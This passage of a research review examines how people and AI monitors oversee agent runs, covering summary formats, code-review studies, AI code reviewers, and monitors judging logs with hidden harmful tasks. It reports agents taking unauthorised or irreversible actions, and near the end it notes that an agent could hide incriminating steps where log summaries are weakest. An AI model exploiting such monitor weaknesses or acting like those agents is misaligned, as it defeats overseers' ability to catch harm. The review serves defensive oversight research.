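Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter accounts of a finished run. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent had answered factual questions correctly. Each account had links to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a cited text, which justified the answer in a few sentences;
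- a list of requirements that the answer had to meet, ticked if the agent had met them, and of assumptions that the agent had made along the way.

| Format | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited text | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 525 s |

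People who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. Another believed the result because the steps seemed logical. Others were reassured by the evidence shown, sometimes without opening all of it.

The aquarium job shows why this reasoning fails. A flowchart of that job would show the agent looking up the ticket prices, multiplying by four visits and comparing the total with the cost of the passes. Those are the right steps, and the flowchart would be the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. A summary of steps is evidence that the agent did the right kind of thing, but it leaves out the details needed to tell whether the agent did each step correctly.

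People can still spot a missing step from a flowchart. In one case, the agent was asked to find Yellowstone hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant rejected its answer because the flowchart had no step for checking whether the reviewers had children.

The ranking of the three formats is much less certain than the explanation. Each format came with its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the wrong answers for the requirements list may simply have been easier to spot. The best and worst formats differed by six judgements. Participants could also answer "insufficient information", which the researchers counted as correct for some questions and not for others.

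People also spent longer with the requirements list and consulted the original record more often: eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text. Some complained that the list wasn't connected to what the agent had done. This may have helped, because it led them back to the record.

### More confidence, same errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements list to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it showed the matching log line and screenshot area. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this linked view and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong, and this time the researchers balanced the questions between the two views.

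Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary record to 77% with the linked view, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgements. The published figures imply that all of this gain came from right answers, since participants rejected two of these with the ordinary record and none with the linked view. With each design they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and accepted the other 11 (46%), so by that measure the new design made no difference to safety.

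Their confidence did change. With the ordinary record, participants rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.05 when they accepted a right one. They were noticeably less sure when they had been fooled, and could have treated that doubt as a reason to look again. With the linked view, the ratings were 4.82 and 4.71, so participants were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones.

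With only 12 people, these results need careful reading. The researchers report each difference as an effect size called Hedges' g,

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s,

where M₁ and M₀ are the averages with the linked view and the ordinary record, s is the typical spread of the scores, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. For confidence in wrongly accepted answers, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the spread is about 1.34, which gives g = 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

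| Measure | Ordinary record | Linked view | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, wrong answers accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

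The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study can't establish that the linked view leaves accuracy unchanged. Only the interval in the last row excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 11 judgements made with each view as independent when they came from the same small group of people. On its own, this study makes false confidence a plausible concern but provides only weak evidence for it.

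### What a tick is worth

The researchers added the ticks by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the requirement still got a green tick. This is realistic, because a program that summarises only the agent's account would make the same mistake. In the aquarium job, a requirement to use the youth ticket price could get a tick because the log contains a youth price, even though the agent had estimated it. The tick adds no new evidence, but to a reader it looks like an independent check.

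Having the agent check its own work helps only partly. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. On average, their checks passed 90% of correct results but caught only 61% of incorrect ones, and barely half of the results that passed were correct. That share would be higher on easier tasks, where agents get fewer results wrong.

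Ticks from independent tests are better evidence, but people can read too much into them too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automated checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks, and in 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

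Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, but their confidence on those tasks hardly changed. The time they spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

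The list of assumptions in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' design avoids part of this problem. The reader can compare an entry such as "Assumes the family does not live in Washington" with what she knows and judge for herself, much as she can with approval screens that state an action's consequence. Participants praised the assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But the summariser can list an assumption only if it recognises that the agent made one, and two participants worried that a short list meant some were missing.

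### Overviews with links to the detail

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a reader needs both an overview for orientation and links to the exact line or screenshot. Their data modestly support this. Participants liked the links and seemed to catch errors faster, but they didn't catch more of them. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a benefit that would appear when people are less diligent. But the researchers placed every link and highlight by hand, and an automatic version would make mistakes.

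The record of a failed run usually contains the detail that a summary should link to. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained information that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The hard part is therefore choosing which line to link to.

The closest thing to a replication is a test in *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026). Its system reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. A user who asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit can see that the agent searched in Highland Park instead. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the right answer each time. They correctly handled 61% of the wrong answers with ordinary source links and a step-by-step log, and 68% with the reopened pages,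 a difference of two cases out of 28.

As in the Microsoft study, speed and confidence improved more clearly than accuracy. The time to reach a correct answer fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Participants also rated the new system much higher for helping them identify problems. Some made the same "reasonable process" error. They checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct, even though the evidence was one click away.

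Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, got a more encouraging result. They turned finished runs into a graph in which users could open each step and see its inputs, settings and outputs. Twenty people judged whether the agent had completed its task. They were right in 7 of 23 sessions with a chat window and progress list, and in 15 of 23 when they also had the graph. The benefit varied with the error:

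| Error | Chat only | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books never went to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Agent treated a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape, as with the missing branch for non-fiction books. It helped least with the fictional place, where every step was in order but one fact was false. This fits the idea that a picture of the process reveals missing and misdirected steps but not badly executed ones.

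But every run in this experiment contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The graph may have made people better at finding errors or only more suspicious, and we can't tell which from the results.

Participants also did better when they compared one source with another, such as the original request with the output. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they did this and in 5 of the 23 in which they didn't. Neither of the two people who looked only at the graph found the error. One participant who didn't compare sources saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, and assumed that the task had been done correctly. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so comparing may not explain the whole difference.

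Larger experiments on short written solutions help explain which kind of structure is useful. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 125 people on school maths problems with mostly faulty solutions. With plain text, participants were right 73.5% of the time. With three interactive versions of the same steps, accuracy rose to between 80.6% and 85.6%, and people were slightly faster. These versions arranged the steps differently and gave each quantity its own colour, but kept the numbers in view.

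Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared different ways of writing out a solution. Their 50 participants slightly preferred a format that stated a plan and then carried it out. Yet with that format they located the planted error in only 57% of faulty solutions, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step text, and raised more false alarms. Together, the two studies suggest that making the details easier to navigate helps more than adding a plan. But the solutions had only about four to seven steps, and plain text would be much harder to work through for an agent's run of 200 steps.

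An overview could also include reasons to doubt the result. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave participants AI answers to exam questions that most of them couldn't solve. With no explanation, participants accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. An explanation arguing that the answer was right raised these figures to 74% and 58%. Compared with no explanation, giving arguments both for and against the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%.

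With 25 people in each group, a seven-point drop could easily be due to chance. The idea would be easy to try in a requirements list by showing, beside each green tick, the best available reason to think it was wrong.

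## Studies of code reviewers

In *code review*, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change itself, not just a summary of it, before it goes into the program. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces formal review to 1976, when Michael Fagan introduced inspections with trained moderators, face-to-face meetings and written checklists. Fagan reported that these could find up to 80% of errors before testing. Review today is usually less formal. The author submits a pull request, which is a set of changed lines with a short description. A reviewer reads it on a web page, comments on individual lines, and approves it or asks for changes.

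A code reviewer can see both the gist of a change, in its description, and every changed line. If she approves a change with a flaw in those lines, she missed a danger that was in front of her, not one that a summary hid or that arose after her approval. Reviewers now face the same test with pull requests from coding agents.

### A flaw that fits its description

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, used a function with the comment "Get the level for an employee, given their employee ID". The function builds a query to the staff database by pasting in whatever the user types. If the user types 1042, the database looks for the employee with that ID. But a user can also type text that adds "or 1 = 1" to the query, which makes every employee match because 1 always equals 1. Attackers use this trick, called SQL injection, to read or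 change records without permission.

The comment is still accurate, because the function does get an employee's level from an ID, and nobody expects a one-line description to cover what happens when the input isn't an ID. Reviewers can notice the missing check only by reading the code more closely.

### What reviewers look for

Braz and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing staff holidays. Some got a version with the SQL injection flaw. The others got a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. (If a program subtracts the days requested from an employee's allowance, for example, a request for minus five days adds five.) The instructions didn't mention security. After the review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability,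 without saying what it was or where, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy, but people were far better at finding the famous one. Many of those who found it said it was common and easy to notice. To find the flaw involving the number, people had to work out for themselves how somebody could abuse the number.

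A quarter of the people who had missed their flaw found it after the warning. Several explained that they had been checking for something else. One wrote, "In the first review I was more inclined to look for code correctness". No group looked again without a warning, so some people might have found the flaw just by rereading. But the researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, and none of the 70 people, out of 146, who missed it the first time found it in the second review. Either rereading alone does little, or people searching for a security flaw overlook other kinds.

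In a later experiment, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 people to four sets of instructions for reviewing the same 160 lines of code, which registered new users on a website. The code had two flaws. It logged the user's password in plain text when a certain error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly.

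| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The researchers summarise this as an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a vulnerability, but in fact the odds (flaws found divided by flaws missed) rose eightfold. Across both flaws, people with a security instruction found 54% and people without one found 12%, so the probability was about four and a half times as high, which is still a large effect for a one-sentence instruction.

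The checklists added no significant benefit, even though both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. A checklist also can't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks. A reminder to check the scrambling method doesn't help someone who thinks MD5 is fine, and one participant with a checklist had "estimated during the review that it was a good choice".

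### The reader's question

All four groups saw the same lines, so the amount of detail can't explain why one group did so much worse. The difference was in what people were looking for. Without a security instruction, reviewers checked whether the code was correct and tidy, which it mostly was. One of them added that "there would be some separate security assessment". That is a natural assumption in a large organisation, but it is dangerous if every reviewer makes it.

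The instruction in this experiment named only a broad category of danger, security, but it helped people find two quite different flaws. This is fairly good news for overseers, who often can't know beforehand which detail will matter but can much more easily know that security matters.

Reviewers can still miss flaws when asked a broad question, though. More than half of the people who were looking for security problems missed the password in the log. In the 2021 experiment, a warning that a vulnerability was definitely present helped only seven of the 52 people who had missed the unchecked number. Both experiments measured only whether people found the flaws, so we can't tell how many harmless lines they would flag if they looked for security problems all day.

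Code reviewers don't reliably consider security unprompted. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 people about the issues they focus on in reviews. Nine mentioned security, but once the survey brought it up, 111 said that they always considered it. Most respondents worked on software where security matters, so irrelevance alone doesn't explain why so few mentioned it. Security also comes up rarely in actual reviews. *SeRe* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a trained classifier to search 373,824 review comments and extracted 6,732 about security, or 1.8%. The low figure doesn't prove neglect, since most changes presumably have no security flaw to discuss, but it does suggest that reviewers seldom think about security.

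Agents could apply this by replacing "Allow this action?" with a question about the user's own rules, such as "Does this file contain anything except totals?" Somebody would have to write that question, or a program would have to derive it from the user's instructions. People might also stop reading the question after seeing it many times, which a single online session can't test.

### Which flaws got past Chromium's reviewers

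Experiments with planted flaws are artificial, so it helps to look at a real project. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's Chromebook operating system, where every change needs a review. They used a case-control design, a method from medicine that compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. They compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security flaw with 374 in which they missed one.

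| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws that show in a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding more of the program. A call to strcpy, which copies text without checking that it fits, is visible on one line. To notice that a program uses memory after releasing it, a reviewer has to connect two places that may be far apart. This distinction is close to the one between local and cumulative violations in an agent's record. Mistakes in how parallel tasks coordinate are an exception,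 because reviewers tend to catch them even though finding them usually requires thinking about several parts of a program at once. The researchers infer that Chromium's developers are good at finding this kind of mistake.

They also fitted a statistical model to 18 features of each review, such as the size of the change and the reviewer's experience. The best predictor was the number of folders the change touched. The more it touched, the less likely reviewers were to catch the flaw. Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws in longer reviews and in files they had often reviewed. If the change was a bug fix, the odds of catching a flaw were 4.55 times as high, perhaps because people are more suspicious of code that has already gone wrong. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

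Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue, haste, or a need for security skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Teams may also give their hardest changes to their most experienced people, which could explain the result.

Some of these numbers are less solid than they look because the researchers collected successes and failures in different ways. They found the successes by searching 404,878 reviews for comments with any of 105 words, including "overflow", "race" and "strcpy", and checking the results by hand. They found the failures by starting from security bugs that the project had later fixed and tracing them back to the changes that had introduced them. The ratio of 516 to 374 is therefore not a catch rate. The 53 to 0 for dangerous functions is suspect for the same reason. The search picks up a reviewer's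 objection to strcpy, but a strcpy that reviewers missed counts as a failure only if it led to a security bug that was later fixed.

The finding about experience has a similar weakness. The reviews span eight years, and the model doesn't control for the date. If more of the missed flaws came from later years, when reviewers had had longer to build up experience, experience would look harmful even if it had no effect. I wouldn't rely on that result without a replication. The contrast between flaws in a few lines and flaws spread across a program is easier to believe, because AI reviewers show it too.

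### Does a description help or mislead?

A description of a code change could help a reviewer see where to look, or it could convince her that there is nothing to find. Most of the evidence concerns whether a change gets accepted. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from a 2019 archive and surveyed 64 developers. The developers valued an explanation of the change and its purpose, but the best predictor of acceptance and reviewer engagement was a statement of the kind of feedback the author wanted.

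That fits with the experiments on security instructions. An author who writes "please check the access rules" tells the reviewer what to look for. When the author is an agent, it may direct the reviewer to the part of the change that it handled best.

Pirouzkhah and colleagues didn't measure missed flaws, so a higher acceptance rate could be good or bad. A clear description makes a sound change easier to approve, and presumably does the same for a flawed one. There is more direct evidence that text can mislead AI reviewers. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that the framing in accompanying text shifted every tested model's judgment of whether code was vulnerable. To test people, researchers could show the same flawed change with and without a confident, accurate description. Inaccurate descriptions are a further problem, and its size depends on how often agents misstate what they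 did.

### Reviewing agents' code for months

Reviewers seem to scrutinize agents' code, at least at first. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over code written by people. Some developers also treat code review as their main check. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed spent less than five minutes on an agent's plan but inspected the resulting code line by line. Skimming a plan is reasonable if the code review stays strict.

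*Habituation at the Gate* covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers between January and July 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. (The rates are low because many reviews only leave comments, without approving or rejecting anything.) From people's earliest tenth of reviews to their latest tenth, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and comments on individual lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

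The researchers think the likeliest explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after a run of good experiences. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. A general drift towards leniency doesn't explain the change, because approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June in the same projects. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either.

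But an approval usually needs no comment, so a reviewer who finds less wrong with the code will approve more and comment less, even if she reads every line as carefully as before. The agents received updates during those months, and the study did not measure whether their code improved. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though that probably reflects their backlog more than how carefully they reviewed.

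A follow-up slightly weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed the same reviews and again found the rise in approvals. They expected comments to become vaguer or more repetitive as reviewers lost interest, but found no such decline. Comments averaged 17.6 words in people's earliest reviews and 17.5 in their latest, and were about equally likely to suggest a specific action. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments apparently had as much substance. Two of the three researchers also worked on the original study, so it is more to their credit that they published a result against their own hypothesis.

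The results of both studies could reflect deserved trust, growing carelessness, or some of each. A company could find out which by regularly planting known flaws in agents' pull requests and comparing the share its reviewers catch in the first month and the sixth. If that share held steady while approvals rose, the extra trust would be deserved.

### How much AI reviewers catch

Many teams now also have an AI model review each change, an everyday use of the AI critics discussed earlier. These reviewers are cheap and avoid the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers, but they still miss many problems.

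Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three recent Claude models as reviewers of 90 code changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' own checks. The reviewer had the original request, the change and the rest of the code, and it could run its own tests. Its effort setting controlled how much work it did before answering.

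| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected only about 9% of correct changes, so they erred mostly by approving wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong change, they usually named the defect that the stricter tests had exposed.

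A reviewer like this is still well worth the roughly nine cents that an average Opus review costs, as long as nobody takes its approval as proof that the code is right. By the researchers' count, about 17% of the Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If Opus reviewed 1,000 such changes at high effort, it would accept about 75 of the 167 wrong ones. Assuming it also rejected 9% of the correct ones, about 9% of the changes it accepted would be wrong, down from 17% before review.

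The true miss rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Reviewers cannot fairly be faulted for not enforcing an unstated requirement. Without those 32 changes, the results are no longer enough to establish that higher effort helps. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product uses AI to review every code change, although these results would not help sell it.

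Other benchmarks give very different figures. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest AI reviewers detected about a third of known defects, while Google's commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1%. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,800 review tasks. The best one, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change was merged and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The tests used different bugs, models and rules for what counts as a catch, so no single catch rate describes AI reviewers in general.

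The 64.2% is probably the most useful figure for an overseer. Those bugs had already got into the program past whatever checks the project had at the time, and an AI reviewer flagged nearly two-thirds of them, so people and AI models evidently don't miss all the same things. But a bug counts as flagged if it appears anywhere in the AI's top five comments, and a person still has to read those comments and recognise the one that matters. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor issues but no more serious ones, so easy comments may well distract reviewers from the important one.

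AI reviewers were also worse at catching bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of a program, as in the Chromium OS study. Giving them more of the program to read doesn't necessarily help. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test on 350 pull requests, all eight models did worse when they received the contents of the changed files as well as the changed lines, and worse again with fuller context. But the benchmark scored them against human reviewers' comments, so a model with more context may have lost marks for raising real problems that the humans hadn't mentioned.

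## Measurements of what AI-written summaries keep and lose

The models tested in SWE-PRBench did worse when they were given more of the program to read, so a shorter text might help a reviewer if it still contains the harmful step. Summaries often keep harmful steps, but mainly when they list each action with exact details such as the recipient, amount or file. Brief accounts of what the user asked for and what the agent did leave out many harmful steps. Summaries can also add things that never happened, including permissions that nobody gave.

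A lot depends on who writes the summary and why. Researchers have tested these kinds:

| Summary | Writer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Factual record of a run | A separate model | Checking rules that somebody may write later |
| Layered summary | A monitoring model | Spotting misuse |
| Compressed guide | A specially trained model | Helping another model read the full log |
| Two-line description of an action | A separate model | Finding odd behaviour across thousands of actions |
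| Handoff note | The agent | Continuing the job when the agent runs out of working memory |

### Records written before anyone knows the rules

In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a writer model read each trajectory once and told it to record what happened, leaving out judgments. They did not tell it which rules would be checked. A reader model then received one rule and the record, but not the trajectory, and gave a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. For comparison, the same reader checked the same rule against the full trajectory. Writer and reader were both Gemma-4-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

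The 900 trajectories came from three existing tests. One test, SHADE-Arena, supplied 300 trajectories in which an agent did an ordinary job. In half of those, the agent also completed a hidden harmful task. The other 600 came from simulated customer service for airlines, shops and a phone company.

Some rules forbade a single action, such as deleting a file. The researchers also reworded these rules in plain language, without the names of software tools. Other rules combined several facts. For example, to check "no email to anyone the user didn't mention", the reader has to compare each recipient with the user's messages. Scripts worked out the right answers from the results in the logs.

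The most useful kind of record was a chronological account of every action, with its targets, amounts and outcome. The researchers asked for an account of about 1,100 tokens (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word), while the median SHADE-Arena log has about 27,800.

They scored each method by its AUC, which measures how well the suspicion scores separate runs that broke a rule from runs that didn't. If s₁ is the score of a randomly chosen rule-breaking run and s₀ the score of a randomly chosen compliant one, then

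AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

Suppose two rule-breaking runs score 9 and 5, and three compliant runs score 2, 5 and 6. Pairing each rule-breaking run with each compliant run makes six pairs. The rule-breaking run scores higher in four and ties in one, so the AUC is 4.5/6, or .75. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives .5.

| Rules | Record | Full log, same model | Full log, 31-billion-parameter model |
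|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | .882 | .881 | .923 |
| SHADE-Arena, reworded | .891 | .836 | .898 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined facts | .777 | .706 | .713 |
| Airline and shop, single action | .938 | .830 | .929 |
| Airline and shop, reworded | .920 | .769 | .829 |
| Airline and shop, combined facts | .825 | .823 | .905 |
| Phone company, single action | .979 | .971 | .992 |
| Phone company, reworded | .966 | .816 | .969 |

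For the same-size reader, the record was at least as good as the full log on all eight sets of rules and significantly better on four, even though it omits most of the log. Checking eight rules on a SHADE-Arena run also took about a fifth as many tokens with the record as with the full log, including the tokens used to write the record.

The record scored higher than the larger model on SHADE-Arena's combined rules, .777 against .713. Most of this lead comes from the rule about recipients the user didn't mention, where the record scored .840 and the larger model .630. On the other three rules, the record averaged .757 and the larger model .741. The larger model was clearly better on the airline and shop rules that required counting orders or adding up payments.

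An overseer needs to know how many violations she would miss, which an AUC doesn't measure. With false alarms limited to 10%, the record helped a lot. The reader caught 60% of violations of SHADE-Arena's combined rules from it and missed the other 40%. With full logs, the larger model caught 45% and the same-size model only 6%.

### A short summary against a detailed one

The experiment also included something close to a direct test of the gist. Using 100 SHADE-Arena runs and the single-action rules, Nagarajan and colleagues gave the same reader several shortened versions of each log:

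| What the reader had | AUC |
|---|---|
| Log shortened by a general-purpose compression program, to the length of a typical record | .513 |
| Concise summary of what the user asked and what the agent did | .743 |
| Detailed record, cut off at 1,600 tokens | .818 |
| Detailed record | .882 |
| Full log | .881 |

The concise summary lost much of what the reader needed, while the detailed record kept almost everything that mattered for these rules. Length accounts for part of the difference, since the researchers capped the concise summary at roughly 1,200 tokens and many of the detailed records ran past 1,600. But an agent usually presents its plan in a few lines, far fewer than 1,200 tokens, so a typical plan summary would presumably do worse.

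The details that mattered most were recipients, amounts and files. The researchers examined 611 successful actions that had one of these. The chronological record kept that detail with the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for a more rigid format in which the same model filled in seven fixed sections. In one case the rigid format reduced ten purchases to a single line and dropped the amount, so nobody could have used the summary to check a spending limit.

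After further training improved the rigid format, the researchers removed its sections one at a time. Removing the list of actions lowered the AUC from .901 to .685, while removing the general summary of the request and the agent's work barely changed it, to .907. For rules like these, a reader who has the list of actions apparently gains nothing from the gist.

The reader sometimes did worse with more text. When it had the full log as well as the record, its AUC fell from .777 to .691 on SHADE-Arena's combined rules and from .920 to .789 on the reworded airline and shop rules. The same-size model read full logs about as well as records if it first had to list the relevant actions, which suggests that much of a record's value comes from having those actions already picked out. Without a record, the reader has to pick them out again for every rule, using about 30,000 tokens each time instead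 of 2,100.

Records also made it easier to apply rules written in ordinary words. When the phone-company rules no longer named the software tools, the same-size reader's AUC with full logs fell from .971 to .816. With records, its AUC changed by less than .02 on all three tests. This is an advantage because people who supervise agents rarely know what the tools are called.

A script can sometimes replace the writer model when logs store the exact arguments of each action. A program that listed only the actions, with their addresses, amounts and file paths, scored .963 on the single-action airline and shop rules, compared with .938 for the record. On the combined rules it scored .496, no better than guessing, because the list left out what the user had said.

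### What the records lost

The records did badly on 159 runs in which agents operated a computer directly. The same reader had an AUC of .770 with the record and .896 with the full log. Most of the evidence was in the contents of files and the output of commands, which took up 14,000 to 15,000 of the average log's 16,800 tokens. The rigid seven-section format had an AUC of .743. Adding the log's entries for actions that changed something on the computer raised that to .855 but made the text nearly as long as the log.

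The records also lost the content of messages. On two further rules, which forbade sharing private information and making transactions nobody had requested, the records trailed the full logs by .127. In the phone-company runs, where customers also used tools, the records often didn't show whether the customer or the agent had taken an action, which caused most of the false alarms on one rule.

The record of the invoice job might or might not reveal the breach. If it includes "copied invoice rows into report.csv" and "sent report.csv to the auditor", a reader has everything needed to catch the breach. But if the copying happened inside a long script and the rows appeared only in the file's contents, the record might keep only the name report.csv. Later readers then couldn't tell the safe run from the unsafe one, which is the same limit any overseer with only a summary faces.

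Later checks that rely on a record will miss any fact it leaves out, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the full logs. They did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer. An agent that knew how the writer worked could put the incriminating part where records are weakest, in a long file or the body of a message.

### Violations missed with the full log open

An AI overseer can fail in ways other than losing information. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 300 agent tasks with safety rules embedded in ordinary work.

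In one task, the agent is told to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. An agent that emails any of them without asking first breaks a safety rule.

The benchmark checks such rules with fixed programs that look for forbidden actions. To see whether an AI judge could replace the programs, Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the complete transcript of each run, including every action, and the programs' source code. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the programs found. Two people reviewed the disputed cases without knowing which system had flagged them, and they agreed with the programs on all 12.

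The researchers then added the audit logs, in which each simulated service had recorded what the agent did to it. The judge missed the same 12 violations, which included irreversible actions taken before confirmation and transactions that nobody had authorised. It also raised two false alarms. The extra evidence didn't help because the judge had the rule and the facts but didn't reliably apply one to the other, and it sometimes explained away the agent's behaviour.

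With only 27 violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 63%. Models stronger than Gemini 3 Flash are now available, and the count leaves out any violation that the programs missed. Still, the result fits the finding that a full log can make a reader perform worse. An overseer should use a program for any rule that a program can check exactly, and save the AI judge for questions that need judgment.

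### Summarizing in layers

If a long record is hard to judge at once, a monitor can summarize it in stages. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a method from Anthropic that summarizes individual interactions, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. A pattern may be visible in the report even when each command looks harmless.

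They tested it on 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or adding a hidden user with full control of the machine. For an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, the monitors detected the following shares of the tasks before any layered summarizing:

| Monitor | Actions only | Actions, the agent's reasoning and the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 55% | 75% |

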